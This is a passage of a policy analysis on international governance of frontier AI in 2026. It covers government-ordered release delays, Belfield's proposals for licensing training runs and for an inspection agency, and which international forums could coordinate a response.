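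A determined government can delay a release very quickly. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the American government barred all non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic had to suspend the models for every customer. This happened within two weeks of an order that expressly ruled out compulsory licences for AI models, so the government had more practical power than its stated policy suggested.

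Other countries took the episode as a warning about their dependence on the United States. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". If several governments agreed on a delay with the same terms for all customers, it would look less like a way to keep a technology from foreigners. But it would do little about loss of control if the company kept using the model internally.

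Limits on training would deal with the danger earlier. In Belfield's scheme, companies would tell their government before starting a training run above a certain size and show that it was acceptably safe. Eventually, such runs might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and some biological experiments already do. Auditors would look for secret runs by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips, without learning anything about the content of the work. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with undeclared training.

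More efficient training would let developers escape the scheme, which is also the main weakness of computing thresholds. Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training across many sites. The legal position is also less favourable than when he wrote in 2024, because the American order of June 2026 rules out compulsory approval. A company could still agree to pause a run at once, but other companies and governments would have to trust that it had done so.

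A treaty could provide the inspectors and penalties needed for countries to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI agency that Belfield proposes, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would start by checking whether companies had published the documents they promised, and would later monitor data centres remotely and inspect them. Only countries with approved rules could import advanced chips. This would be a strong penalty for most countries but a weaker one for China, because the United States already restricts its access to chips. The United States would have to offer to restore some of that access for the threat of losing it to work well.

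Critics of the nuclear comparison object that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield replies that testing will supply evidence about the danger, and that inspectors can monitor training even if they cannot see the finished model. He also notes that the nuclear agency began with limited rules for research and small power reactors, and that 178 countries have since joined.

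Ratification could be slow, especially in the United States. A full treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and some treaties have waited in committee for decades. The president can also make binding agreements with a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or in some cases without Congress. Guzman and Meyer add that a difficult procedure has one advantage, which is that a government that goes through it shows other countries that it is serious.

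### Where else governments could meet

The summit series is one of several places where governments discuss AI.

| Forum | Members | Powers | Ability to meet quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Whoever the host invites | None in law | No procedure for an extraordinary meeting |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Discussion only | Poor; next session in May 2027 |
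| UN Security Council | 15 countries, five with a veto | Can bind all UN members and impose sanctions | Within hours |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Political promises | Within days, by video |
| G20 | 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union | Political promises | Took about two months in 2008 and 2020 |
| OECD | Mostly rich economies, without China | Standards and data; binding decisions are possible if members agree | Good for officials, who have a permanent base in Paris |
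| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, including China and Russia | General aims of cooperation; no known power over companies | Untested |

The Security Council has by far the strongest formal powers. It could order every country to report incidents or to stop exporting certain chips. But the United States and China can each veto such an order, so the Council could act only if both agreed. After such an agreement, it would be most useful for extending the same duties to countries that had not taken part, though those countries might well resent rules written by two powers.

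The UN Global Dialogue best answers that complaint, because every UN member could take part in its first session, in July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) presented avoiding such harm as central to the meeting. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), António Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

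Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments gave top priority to help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups prioritised safety. This helps explain why poorer countries object when richer ones hold small meetings about catastrophe. Belfield's proposed agency would address both priorities by sharing the benefits of AI and inspecting it. A small group could also act first in an emergency and report to the others within days, but this would work only if its members shared their evidence.

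The Dialogue would be a poor place to handle an emergency. The General Assembly has so far approved only one more session, and the United States sent a White House adviser to the July meeting rather than a minister. Some experts at a discussion that Brookings helped to organise found the talks abstract, though several saw them as poorer countries' first real chance to influence the rules. One suggested that the UN could best serve by coordinating existing bodies.

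The complaint that summits neglect the harms AI already causes applies less to the meetings of 2026 than to Bletchley Park. At the Dialogue, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that 96% of sexual deepfakes reportedly target women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The G7 leaders agreed to act against AI-generated images of child abuse. Current harms and existential risk do compete for ministers' limited time, but a rule requiring companies to report incidents and let outsiders test their systems would help with both.

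At the **G7** summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the leaders discussed AI over a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several smaller companies. The wars in Ukraine and Iran took up most of the summit. Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) lists India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates among the guests, but not China. The G7 can respond quickly and includes the country with the most frontier companies, so it could agree on a delay or a round of tests among allies, but it could not reassure those allies about Chinese developers.

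The lunch also shows why people worry about the influence of companies. Its theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, which assumes that deployment should be rapid. In July a new UN-backed commission went further and made executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic full members alongside heads of state. Governments need to hear from companies, which can delay a release faster than any parliament, but they don't need companies in the room when they decide what to do. Ministers could question the executives in the morning, ask their own testers about the answers, and negotiate in the afternoon with neither group present.

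The G20 includes the United States and China, along with India, Brazil and South Africa. That makes it better suited than the G7 to a political bargain about frontier AI, but its leaders normally meet once a year and have many other subjects to discuss. The OECD is more useful for technical work. Governments could adopt its classification of AI incidents as a common definition, though China would have to accept a standard it had no part in writing.

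China's World AI Cooperation Organization is based on a treaty, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), but the treaty does not make its promises strong. Its aims, as given in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), are to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Experts at the Brookings discussion saw more optics than clear commitments. Without the United States, the organization could not coordinate a response to a danger in an American laboratory. It might help bring its members into an agreement that the United States and China had reached elsewhere.

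The informality of the summit series is an advantage because a host can invite American and Chinese ministers, the main developers and the institutes that test their models without amending a charter or asking for a vote. The Security Council could then make an agreement legally binding, and the Global Dialogue could present it to the rest of the world. But someone would have to convene the meeting, and the United States and China would both have to agree to attend.
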